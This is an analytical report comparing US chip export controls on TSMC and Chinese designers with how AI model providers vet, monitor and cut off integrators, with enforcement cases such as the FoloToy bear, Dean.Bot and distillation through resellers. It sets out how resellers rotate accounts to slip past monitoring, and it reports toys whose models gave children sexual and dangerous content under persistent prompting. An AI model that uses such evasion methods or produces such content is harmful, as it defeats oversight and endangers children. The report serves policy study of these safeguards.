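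One such doubt was whether the licence requirement still covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS had imposed that requirement in November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance in June 2026 confirming that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. So for about a year, companies that wanted to comply had reason to be unsure whether the controls covered one of the most obvious ways to evade them.

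Meanwhile, the government relaxed its position on some finished American chips. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January allowed BIS to consider licences to export processors in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what customers in the United States had received, and the chips could not take up foundry capacity that American customers needed. The Chinese buyer also had to check its own customers to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely.

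### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued a new rule on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. The main change for foundries is that designers in certain countries can no longer use the two packaging routes. 이 reports that neither a foundry's own check nor an approved packager's check now counts if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in one of five countries where BIS considers diversion likely: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

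TSMC can still count the 9 billion transistors in the Shanghai company's dashboard chip, but the count no longer overcomes the presumption. Only approved or authorised status can do that now, and a company with headquarters in China can't get either under the January 2025 criteria, so it needs a licence. A similar company in Singapore can apply for approval, but it can't rely on TSMC's count while it waits.

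This is a large retreat from BIS's approach in 2025, when it trusted a foundry that packaged a chip itself to produce what it called a "credible, reliable assessment". In November, BIS decided that for some customers even an accurate assessment was not enough, because each chip could pass the test even if the buyer's purpose was unacceptable. It moved the decision from the foundry back to the government.

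The rule also covers computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a particular chip could therefore lawfully rent time on the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia. BIS (2026) says the new rule treats remote access more like physical shipments than before.

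Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that it knows will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to such a company's foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a leading laboratory uses to train a model.

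Morrison Foerster points out that an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites, because data centres that share work over a network count together. A later change of use can also require a licence, for example when a data centre buys chips for a local bank and then rents them to a Chinese AI company. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts in online shops and social media are exempt.

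These checks are likely to be more informative than a foundry's, because a data centre operator deals with its customer every day and can see how much computing the customer uses. A foundry can only vet the customer before supplying it. The operator may still struggle to find out who owns the customer. The rule requires a licence only where the supplier has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, although it also requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers' ownership.

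The same rule removes the export classification for AI model weights (a model's trained parameters), which the AI Diffusion Rule had created to control the export of certain models. The immediate effect is small because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. But the United States now has detailed controls on the chips that run a model and no special classification for the model itself. Such a classification would not have prevented distillation, which uses a model's answers rather than its weights.

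### How the foundries reacted

TSMC quickly told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to two people familiar with the matter cited by Reuters in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers would generally have to use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and could not use HBM or advanced packaging even with those. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new regulations.

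Its guidance also called for closer checks on customers' locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes. These checks apply to orders through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. They go well beyond comparing a name with a list, and might have raised questions about Sophgo.

*TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that both foundries told customers certain deliveries would stop while they applied for licences. It also cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had put shipments on hold for several designers outside China as well. Phone and car chips were among those affected.

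It is too early to tell how much of this is permanent. Some customers may get licences, and TSMC may release other orders after its review. Foundries have good reason to be cautious at first, because they lose only one sale if they wrongly hold back a dashboard chip, but wrongly shipping an AI chip could bring a long investigation and a penalty of twice its value. Since the rule punishes only wrongful shipments, foundries will tend to wrongly hold back more orders.

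### What the controls stopped and what got through

The controls worked best against a company that BIS had named. Huawei lost open access to TSMC in 2020 and had no equivalent supplier for its phones for about three years. Nobody has shown a comparable effect from the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, partly because rejected purchases leave little public trace. The rule certainly made a purchase like Sophgo's harder and may have deterred one, but the public evidence can't separate its effect from that of the government's November 2024 order to TSMC or the publicity around the case.

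The largest known leak came before the rule and exceeded what China could then easily produce itself. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend processors that year. If each used two dies, the Sophgo dies would have supplied five to seven years of production at that rate. Kessler was defending his agency's controls, so he had some reason to prefer a low figure. Even if the true capacity was three times as high, Sophgo's orders would have equaled about two years of Huawei's output.

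Some advanced production for Chinese companies also continued under the rule. According to The Straits Times, a source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026. Reuters could not confirm the arrangements. These orders may well have been lawful, since the rule allowed TSMC to supply chips that passed its checks. If so, the problem was where BIS had set the limit, not a failure by TSMC. Renting chips abroad was also lawful, and TSMC could not have prevented it however carefully it checked its customers.

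There is no good count of the legitimate trade the controls have blocked. BIS expected the 2025 rule to bring 375 more licence applications a year, a modest number for a worldwide industry. The November rule is likely to have a larger effect, because it removes the route that makers of ordinary chips had been using. It mainly burdens Chinese designers of phone, television and car chips, and small firms in the five added countries. Korean companies may also lose business, since six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean.

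Chinese factories have replaced part of the lost supply. In 2023, SMIC made a 7-nanometre phone processor without the most advanced lithography machines, which China has never been able to buy. Making such chips in large numbers is harder. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in samples of the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's best AI processor, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei was apparently still using its stock of TSMC dies a year after TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo.

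Chinese customers' choices suggest that the gap remained in 2026. Designers that could have gone to SMIC kept using TSMC's 7-nanometre process for as long as they were allowed, and BIS considered Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres important enough for a separate rule. SMIC's foundry revenue was still less than a tenth of TSMC's, and much of it came from older kinds of chip. The November rule gives Chinese designers a stronger reason to help SMIC improve, because even a company that makes car dashboards now has to plan for losing access to TSMC.

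## What can a model foundry see and control in its customers' products?

Because Anthropic and OpenAI keep control of a model after the sale, they can give an integrator access after a light check and look more closely later. How much they see and do in practice depends on their policies and on what they have promised the customer. The two companies' policies apply to most of the market for model APIs.

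### Getting an account

The ten-person company that makes the repair tool may never have to prove its identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity and business checks "for a few use cases". A customer may face these checks when it asks for certain capabilities or during a routine review. An organisation being checked gives its legal name, address and registration number. The person acting for it shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images.

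Under its *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask a business for official documents, a tax number, and an account of what the business does or intends to do with the models. It may check the answers against company registers and tax records, and screen the business for risk. One person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to run several shell companies under the same director. But a business that fails the check keeps its existing access, so verification limits who can use particular models and features and doesn't keep anyone off the platform.

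These checks establish who the customer is and reveal very little about its product, such as whether anyone has tested it.

A foundry can also refuse customers because of who owns them. Anthropic already barred customers in China and some other places. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any firm, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in those places. Anthropic argued that governments could force such owners to share data or help intelligence services, and that the firms might use Claude for distillation. The Decoder reported that the ban also applies to organisations that reach Claude through a cloud service, and that an Anthropic executive expected to lose some business to competitors. Anthropic made this change nine months before BIS confirmed that its licence requirement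 for advanced chips covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

The 50% line can be hard to check. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of an integrator. The Chinese company's share of the integrator is only 36%, but it controls the integrator through two majorities. Anthropic's ban probably covers this case, because it applies to any ownership structure that puts a company under such control. But a form that asks only for a name, an address and a registration number would not reveal the arrangement.

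### What an integrator agrees to

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. It applies to integrators, customers who use Claude through a cloud host, and the end users of integrators' products. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify older rules for models that now do longer and more independent work.

Its universal standards bind everyone. They list prohibitions under 15 headings, covering subjects such as weapons, malware, fraud, covert surveillance and networks of fake accounts. Some protect Anthropic's control over its own service by barring customers from training an AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, reselling access through unauthorised routes, or opening a new account after a ban. Anthropic may agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate.

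Stricter requirements apply to "high-risk" uses. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited these requirements to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses, so a firm that sold employers a tool for ranking job applicants could have argued that it was exempt. The 2026 policy drops that limit and applies to anyone who uses the models to make a high-risk recommendation about an individual in any of 11 areas, including medicine, law, credit, housing and employment, and it lists ranking job candidates as one of these uses.

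The integrator, or the customer using its product, must then have a qualified person "meaningfully review" the recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. One of them must also tell the individual that AI helped produce it. Some decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual, such as paying an insurance claim, don't need the review.

These rules have some odd results for the repair tool. If a landlord asks it whether to end a tenancy, the answer falls under housing and a qualified person must review it. If a tenant mentions a headache and the tool interprets the symptom, that is probably medical advice. But a message saying only that the boiler smells of gas seems to fall outside all 11 areas, although a gas leak is the most dangerous problem a tenant is likely to report. The customer would then have only a general duty, under Anthropic's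 *Commercial Terms of Service*, to judge whether outputs suit its purpose and where a human should review them.

The requirements are more concrete for machines. If the company lets the model restart boilers remotely without human approval, in a way that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if the connection to Anthropic fails. The boiler, or a controller that works independently of the model, must enforce limits on things like temperature and pressure. This last requirement is probably the most useful because it still protects people when the model is wrong.

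Other guidelines apply whether or not a use is high-risk. Public-facing chatbots must disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface. Products for minors must follow additional guidelines and the relevant laws. Integrators that build agents are responsible for what those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems.

Anthropic's commercial terms oblige customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. This right to ask is weaker than the inspection rights Van Loo describes in other industries, which let a large firm examine its partner's operations directly.

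### Limits in the model and around it

An integrator can ignore a contract more easily than it can ignore a model's refusals. If a laboratory has trained its model to decline requests for help with a nerve agent, the model will usually decline them in every customer's product, including the repair company's. This protection requires no logs or knowledge of the customer, and it works the same way on a cloud host's computers. Its main weakness is that fine-tuning, where the laboratory offers it, can make the model less likely to refuse.

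Laboratories also put filters around the model. OpenAI distinguishes a refusal by the model from a system-level measure that blocks, slows or reroutes a request before the model completes it. An integrator's software may then receive an error code instead of an answer. Anthropic has used rerouting with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry could go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic put this at under 5% of sessions. That figure is an average across products, and a tool for biologists would presumably trigger the filter much more often than a tool for landlords.

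A filter or a refusal can depend only on what is in the request. Anthropic's policy allows a customer to probe a computer system for weaknesses if the system's owner has authorised it, and forbids the same work without authorisation. The two requests might be worded identically. A user can say that the owner agreed, but the model usually cannot check.

### Reading the traffic

Both companies run classifiers, programs that score requests and replies for signs of misuse. By default, OpenAI also logs all use of its API and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the classifiers' results. For its most capable models, Anthropic normally keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days before deleting them, and automated systems review the stored data. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists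 six such models, all designated since June 2026.

A foundry stores data to find misuse that doesn't show in a single exchange. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or which security tools might detect it. Each question could come from an employee doing ordinary security work, but together they might be preparation for an attack.

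Laboratories can study how their models are used on a scale that no chip foundry could attempt. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke its rules on election integrity, which would be about five in a sample of 250,000. However, Anthropic writes the standing instructions for its own app and has a direct relationship with the account holder, and it has neither advantage with an integrator's product.

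When misuse is this rare, most alarms are false. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations. At the rate Anthropic found, a million conversations would include 20 violations. The classifier would catch 18 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be genuine. To find the genuine ones, someone has to read the conversations or check the account's other activity. A laboratory that can do neither must either ignore most alarms or punish many innocent customers.

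### Slowing, suspending and ending service

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warthe customer, limit how fast the customer can send requests, or suspend or terminate the customer's access. Suspension is usually the quickest serious step. Under the commercial terms, Anthropic can suspend all or part of a customer's service once it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but it isn't liable for business the customer loses. Ending the contract for a serious breach takes 30 days' notice, and the customer can keep the contract by fixing the breach in that time. Anthropic can terminate immediately only where the law forbids the service.

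These powers affect products already in use. A chip customer that is cut off can keep building from stock, as Huawei apparently did, but an integrator needs the laboratory to run the model for each request. If the laboratory stops doing so, every copy of the product that depends on the model stops responding.

The suddenness is also a reason for the laboratory to hesitate. If Anthropic suspended the repair company because of one abusive user, thousands of innocent tenants could stop getting replies to their messages. Blocking single requests does much less damage but lets the abusive user try again. A suspended integrator may also switch to another supplier.

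### Trusted access for security work

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme is the strictest example of these controls. Security researchers need help with requests that a model would normally refuse, such as how an attacker might exploit a flaw they have found, but offering that help to everyone would also help attackers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The first organisations to sign up included Bank of America, Cisco and Nvidia.

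The scheme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red allows advanced security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. The models refuse less in both tiers, except that Blue customers get the standard safeguards with GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model. Red customers need further approval to use a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, and the API accepts requests for it only from approved network addresses.

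Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security expertise and the work they plan to do. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Individuals must be at least 18 and can normally apply only for Blue. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI checks their government ID and other signals, such as the health of their device.

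Individual members must also log in with a hardware passkey, a secret code that stays on a small physical device. A thief who tricks a member into revealing a password still can't use the account without the device. OpenAI announced this rule for 1 September 2026, and its help pages later gave existing members until 1 October. The passkey doesn't stop a member who passes every check and then attacks somebody.

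Once a member is approved, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for particular staff or projects, and it then has to be active for each request. This lets OpenAI relax its safeguards for a bank's security team without relaxing them for the rest of the bank. However, OpenAI has had to remove some individual members and ask them to reapply after it corrected a technical fault in its verification process.

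OpenAI forbids members to use Daybreak in products for customers or to pass access on to anyone else, which avoids the problem of unknown end users. Through a partner programme, however, it lets approved firms put its cyber models into their own security products and services. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes partners building and validating those products, including their safeguards and controls, with help from OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI therefore sees the finished product before customers use it, which rarely happens with an ordinary integrator. The method needs a lot of engineers' time for each product, so it would be hard to extend to thousands of small firms.

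Anthropic similarly offers its Mythos models only to approved partners, and it runs verification programmes through which people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards on other models. These schemes resemble the list of approved chip designers under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, except that the laboratory does the vetting rather than the government.

### Models rented from a cloud host

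An integrator can buy access to Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of from Anthropic. The cloud provider then has the integrator's billing details and runs the computers, so it is better placed than Anthropic to know who the integrator is. Anthropic's usage policy still applies, but what Anthropic can see depends on the model. For the six covered models, the 30-day rule applies on every platform. For other Claude models, how long anyone keeps the data depends on the integrator's existing agreement and settings.

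OpenAI similarly restricts access to its riskiest services. Customers can use Daybreak through Amazon's cloud, but they still need OpenAI's approval. So moving to a cloud host doesn't free an integrator from the strictest controls. With less capable models, the laboratory depends more on the host to notice a suspicious customer.

### Agreements not to keep data

Many banks, hospitals and law firms can't let an outside company store what they send to a model. Laboratories therefore offer zero data retention, which means they don't keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI's customers need approval for this, and they become responsible for ensuring their own users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still runs automated checks on each exchange as it happens, but it can't read the exchange later or connect it with one from the week before. It makes an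 exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review.

Some customers have reduced logging because of where they want their data stored. To keep API data in Canada or Japan, for example, an integrator must have either zero data retention or a related setting that also keeps most content out of OpenAI's monitoring logs. A rule meant to protect privacy can therefore limit how much the supplier sees of how people use its models.

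In June 2026 Anthropic decided that zero retention was too risky for its strongest models. It required 30 days' storage for Fable 5, overriding earlier agreements. Anthropic said in a risk report, quoted by Axios, that it expected the decision to be unpopular and to threaten its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it announced Private Safety Processing, a system that it said would detect patterns across exchanges without giving its staff access to the content. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the data stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can decrypt. Software looks for signs of misuse across related exchanges. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The customer can choose to share more,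 for instance to appeal against a penalty.

In September Anthropic announced something similar in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The system, designed with more than 100 customers, can store monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. It sends warnings directly to the customer, and Anthropic's staff do not need to review them. Until it is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, although Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check all their traffic.

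Anthropic took the stricter position alone and reversed most of it within a few months. Competition was probably one reason, and its largest customers' legal obligations were clearly another. The compromise is still better for safety than plain zero retention, because it lets software connect exchanges made days apart.

How well warning the customer works depends on who is misbehaving. If a thief has stolen a bank employee's login, the bank's security team is the right group to warn, because they know what the employee normally does and can phone to ask. If the company itself is running a fraud, the warning goes to the people committing it. OpenAI would at least learn the alert's category and severity, and could use them to decide on a penalty. But when most alarms are false, a category is weak evidence for cutting off a large customer.

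OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read the content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which would give a guilty customer time to stop or move elsewhere.

### Users whom only the integrator knows

The tenant in the repair example has an account with the repair company, or perhaps only with her landlord. The model foundry may receive her message without learning who sent it. Under the foundry's terms, the integrator is responsible for everything that happens under its account, and the foundry relies on the integrator to find and remove abusive users.

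This makes it harder to spot misuse spread across several products. A person could ask about a software flaw through a coding assistant and about remote access through a general chatbot. If both products run on the same model, the laboratory may have both halves of the plan in its logs, under two companies' names, while each integrator can see only its own half. An integrator could help by attaching the same scrambled code to all of one user's requests, but codes from two unrelated firms would not match unless the firms shared information about their users.

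A foundry can also have trouble telling whether a product's users are minors, because a child's question about homework can look much like an adult's. Anthropic can require extra protection in products for minors, but the integrator is usually the one that knows whether it is selling to schools.

### Harm outside the conversation

Some failures don't show up in the logs the laboratory receives. A bad answer about a gas leak would appear there, and someone reading it might recognise the danger. But if the model correctly advises the tenant to leave and a fault in the integrator's software stops the message from being displayed, the logs will show nothing wrong. The landlord may hear what happened and may tell the integrator, but Anthropic or OpenAI will probably find out only if somebody reports it.

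The same gap affects the high-risk requirements. A foundry can see in its logs that a model recommended rejecting a tenant's application, but it normally can't see whether a qualified person reviewed the recommendation or just approved 200 of them in ten minutes. Anthropic relies on human review for the decisions it considers most likely to harm individuals, and the integrator or its customer carries out that review.

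### The same controls at a chip foundry

Most of these controls have a rough counterpart in the chip industry. The exception is monitoring after delivery, which a chip foundry cannot do but a model foundry can where its agreements allow.

| Means of control | At a model foundry | Nearest counterpart at a chip foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Identity and business checks for some customers; bans by country and ownership | A vetting form for each authorised designer, with quarterly reports to BIS |
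| Contract terms | A usage policy that covers integrators and their end users | The designer's description of its chip, which foundries could generally accept before 2025 |
| Built-in limits | Trained refusals, and filters that block or reroute requests | A limit on transistors per package, which restricts a chip's power but not its use |
| Monitoring | Classifiers on live traffic, and stored data that the laboratory or the customer holds | None after shipping; an outside laboratory found the Sophgo dies by opening a processor |
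| Refusal | Throttling, suspension or termination, with immediate effect on products in use | An end to future shipments; chips already delivered keep working |
| Strictest tier | Vetted access to models that refuse less, with resale forbidden | Approved designer status, which the US government grants |

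## Have model foundries enforced their rules against integrators?

Model foundries have cut off several business customers since 2023, in some cases within days of a public report. They have been less reliable at finding violations themselves. In the best-documented case of a dangerous product, a consumer group discovered that an AI teddy bear would say unsafe things to children, and OpenAI suspended the bear's maker the next day.

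### The teddy bear

The Singapore company FoloToy makes Kumma, a $99 plush bear with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested the bear and three other AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* for the US PIRG Education Fund, which surveys the toy market every year. PIRG published the results on 13 November 2025, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025).

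The bear's owner could choose its AI model through a web portal, and the failures differed by model. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that the sexual conversations came from the default, OpenAI's GPT-4o. With simple but persistent prompting, the bear explained sexual fetishes in detail, and it once asked a tester posing as a child which would be the most fun to explore. Running a model from the French company Mistral, the bear told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light a match.

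The researchers accepted that few children would raise such subjects or ask follow-up questions as an adult would, but they were surprised that the bear kept introducing new sexual material on its own. Their tests show what the bear could say when an adult kept questioning it, not how often children heard such material.

On 14 November PIRG announced that OpenAI had told it of FoloToy's suspension. An NPR report carried by OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), dates the suspension a few days later, but PIRG's dated statement is the better evidence. OpenAI's rules forbid any use of its services that endangers or sexualises minors. OpenAI told Fox Business that it monitors and enforces these rules for every developer that uses its API (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*).

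That statement did not explain why the monitoring had not stopped Kumma before PIRG published. Unless FoloToy had a zero-retention agreement, the GPT-4o conversations would have been in OpenAI's logs, so OpenAI probably had the evidence and either missed it or did not act on it in time. OpenAI could not have seen the advice about knives and matches, because those requests went to Mistral's model. Suspending FoloToy from OpenAI's service did not cut off its access to that model.

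FoloToy took its AI toys off the market and promised a safety audit of all its products. It resumed sales in late November, after what it described as a full week of review and testing. Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, among the choices in the bear's portal. Neither company would say whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension. But AFP reported that FoloToy's website listed a different supplier, the Coze platform of the Chinese company ByteDance. Both reports could be correct, since the bear had offered a choice of models before. Outsiders can't tell whether FoloToy returned to OpenAI, changed supplier or did both.

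PIRG tested the bear again in December and found that it no longer explained fetishes or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025). The suspension may have helped, but the bad publicity and the prospect of losing Christmas sales may have too. FoloToy said it had strengthened its own filters. Landymore thinks most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. If so, switching to a better model improved the toy's safety more than the week of auditing did.

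### The same problem a year later

By December 2025, OpenAI was investigating another toymaker, Alilo. In November 2026 Alilo's Smart AI Bunny was one of seven chatbot toys in PIRG's next round of tests. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the bunny and a $120 panda from GoLabs gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a short test before launch might have missed this.

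It is unclear whose model the bunny was using by then, so its failure may be weak evidence about OpenAI's investigation. The known sanction this time came from a retailer, Amazon. On 23 November, more than 150 organisations and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay asking them to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports, citing the advocacy group Fairplay, that Amazon had removed products from eight brands, including Alilo and GoLabs, by 3 December.

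Amazon can't read a toy's conversations, but it can stop selling the toy whichever model it uses. A toymaker that depends on online sales may find this harder to get around than a laboratory's refusal, because it can change models more easily than it can replace Amazon's customers. However, Amazon said that brands already needed its approval before selling AI toys, which evidently had not kept these products out, and Fairplay found a few toys still on sale after the removals.

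### The candidate's chatbot

In January 2024, OpenAI acted for the first time against a developer over a political campaign. The developer, a start-up called Delphi, had used OpenAI's technology to build Dean.Bot, a bot that talked with voters as if it were Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. Delphi had been hired by a super PAC, a committee that raises money to support a candidate independently of the official campaign.

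OpenAI's rules banned both political campaigning and impersonating a person without consent. According to GZERO Media's *AI has entered the race to primary Joe Biden* (2024), OpenAI shut down the bot and suspended its developer on Friday 19 January, after the bot had run for only a few days. The New Hampshire primary was the following Tuesday, so a suspension a week later would have come after the vote.

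The case was unusually easy to judge because the bot was public, openly described itself as AI, and had a name that made its purpose obvious, so nobody needed to search the logs. Even so, the two companies disagreed about whether the developer had knowingly broken OpenAI's rules. OpenAI said it had, in a statement to Reuters carried by Rappler. Delphi's co-founder, Dara Ladjevardian, said the company had "incorrectly" believed that the rules allowed a supportive committee to make such a bot, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI Bans Developer Over Bot Mimicking Presidential Candidate*. If Ladjevardian was right, a short conversation before launch could have prevented the violation.

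A month earlier, OpenAI had suspended ByteDance after a journalist reported that the company was using GPT's outputs to train a competing model. OpenAI described ByteDance's use of the API as minimal in a statement quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's account after it used GPT* (2023). Small volumes are harder for a supplier to notice, and an outsider again knew about the use before the supplier did.

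### Copying through resellers

Laboratories have done more of their own investigation into large-scale copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax.

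Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, so the laboratories bought access from resellers, which Anthropic calls proxy services. A reseller of this kind hides its customers in a few steps:

1. It collects a large number of accounts. Some it opens with false details, and criminals also trade in stolen AI accounts and hijacked API keys, as Rapid7 (2026) describes.
2. The customer sends a request to the reseller's computer instead of to the laboratory.
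3. The reseller forwards the request through one of its accounts, and may use a different account for the next request.
4. The laboratory sends its reply to the reseller, which passes it on.

The laboratory sees an account holder, a payment method and a network address, none of which belongs to the real customer. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Some of its traffic went through cloud hosts, so no single company could see all of it.

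Spreading requests out makes each account look ordinary. The 16.5 million exchanges average about 690 per account, which a small business could easily generate. It also weakens systems that look for misuse across several conversations. If an attacker sends 1,000 related requests through 500 accounts, each account carries only two of them, among hundreds from other people. When the laboratory closes an account, the reseller can move the customer to another, and the customer may never notice. If the account was stolen, the ban locks out its rightful owner.

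Anthropic identified the three laboratories by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests in a coordinated rhythm. Technical details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Other companies had also seen some of the same customers on their own platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax before it had released the model it was training. Of these cases, this came closest to prevention, but the campaign had still collected millions of answers by the time it ended. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

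This method works well against copying because copying needs an enormous number of similar requests. Someone planning a single cyberattack might need only a few hundred, which would be much harder to detect.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has now linked resold access to such attacks. In November 2026 it reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were adapting security-testing software and running it on either "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC did not name the resellers or the laboratories whose models they sold, and Martin gives no figure for how many attacks used resold models. The warning suggests that criminals still found the trade useful nine months after Anthropic described it.

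Anthropic says that it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most, and that it shares warning signs with other laboratories and cloud hosts. Sharing should help, since a reseller that loses its accounts at one laboratory can otherwise open new ones at another. But resellers sign up under false names, much like the little-known company whose order for TSMC dies reached Huawei, and tighter verification will not stop a reseller with convincing documents.

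### A suspension by mistake

Stricter enforcement also catches innocent customers. On 17 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 staff accounts at a company called Belo. Its email gave no details of the alleged violation, and the only way to appeal was an online form, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained publicly, and Anthropic restored the accounts after 15 hours. An automated system had apparently flagged Belo by mistake. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the complaint sped up the correction, but other users said they had waited months for an answer to the same form.

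Belo's employees used Claude for their own work, so the damage seems to have been limited to the company. The same mistake with an integrator would have cut off the integrator's users too.

Molina concluded that a company should never rely on one supplier. If many integrators follow this advice, mistaken suspensions will do less harm. Justified ones will also have less effect, because an offender will already have another model connected. A laboratory can reduce this problem by explaining its decisions and reviewing appeals quickly. It could also restrict only the account that triggered the alarm while it investigates, unless the whole company seems to be involved.

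OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from Cursor after SpaceX acquired the company. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites doubts that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, rather than a harmful product.

### What account counts leave out

Anthropic's figure of 24,000 fraudulent accounts describes the size of three copying campaigns, not the total number of accounts that Anthropic banned, and it doesn't separate integrators from other customers. The number of banned accounts can also rise without any improvement in safety. If a reseller replaces every account it loses, the laboratory can ban thousands of accounts and still face the same reseller. Mistaken bans would also increase the total, unless the laboratory subtracted successful appeals.

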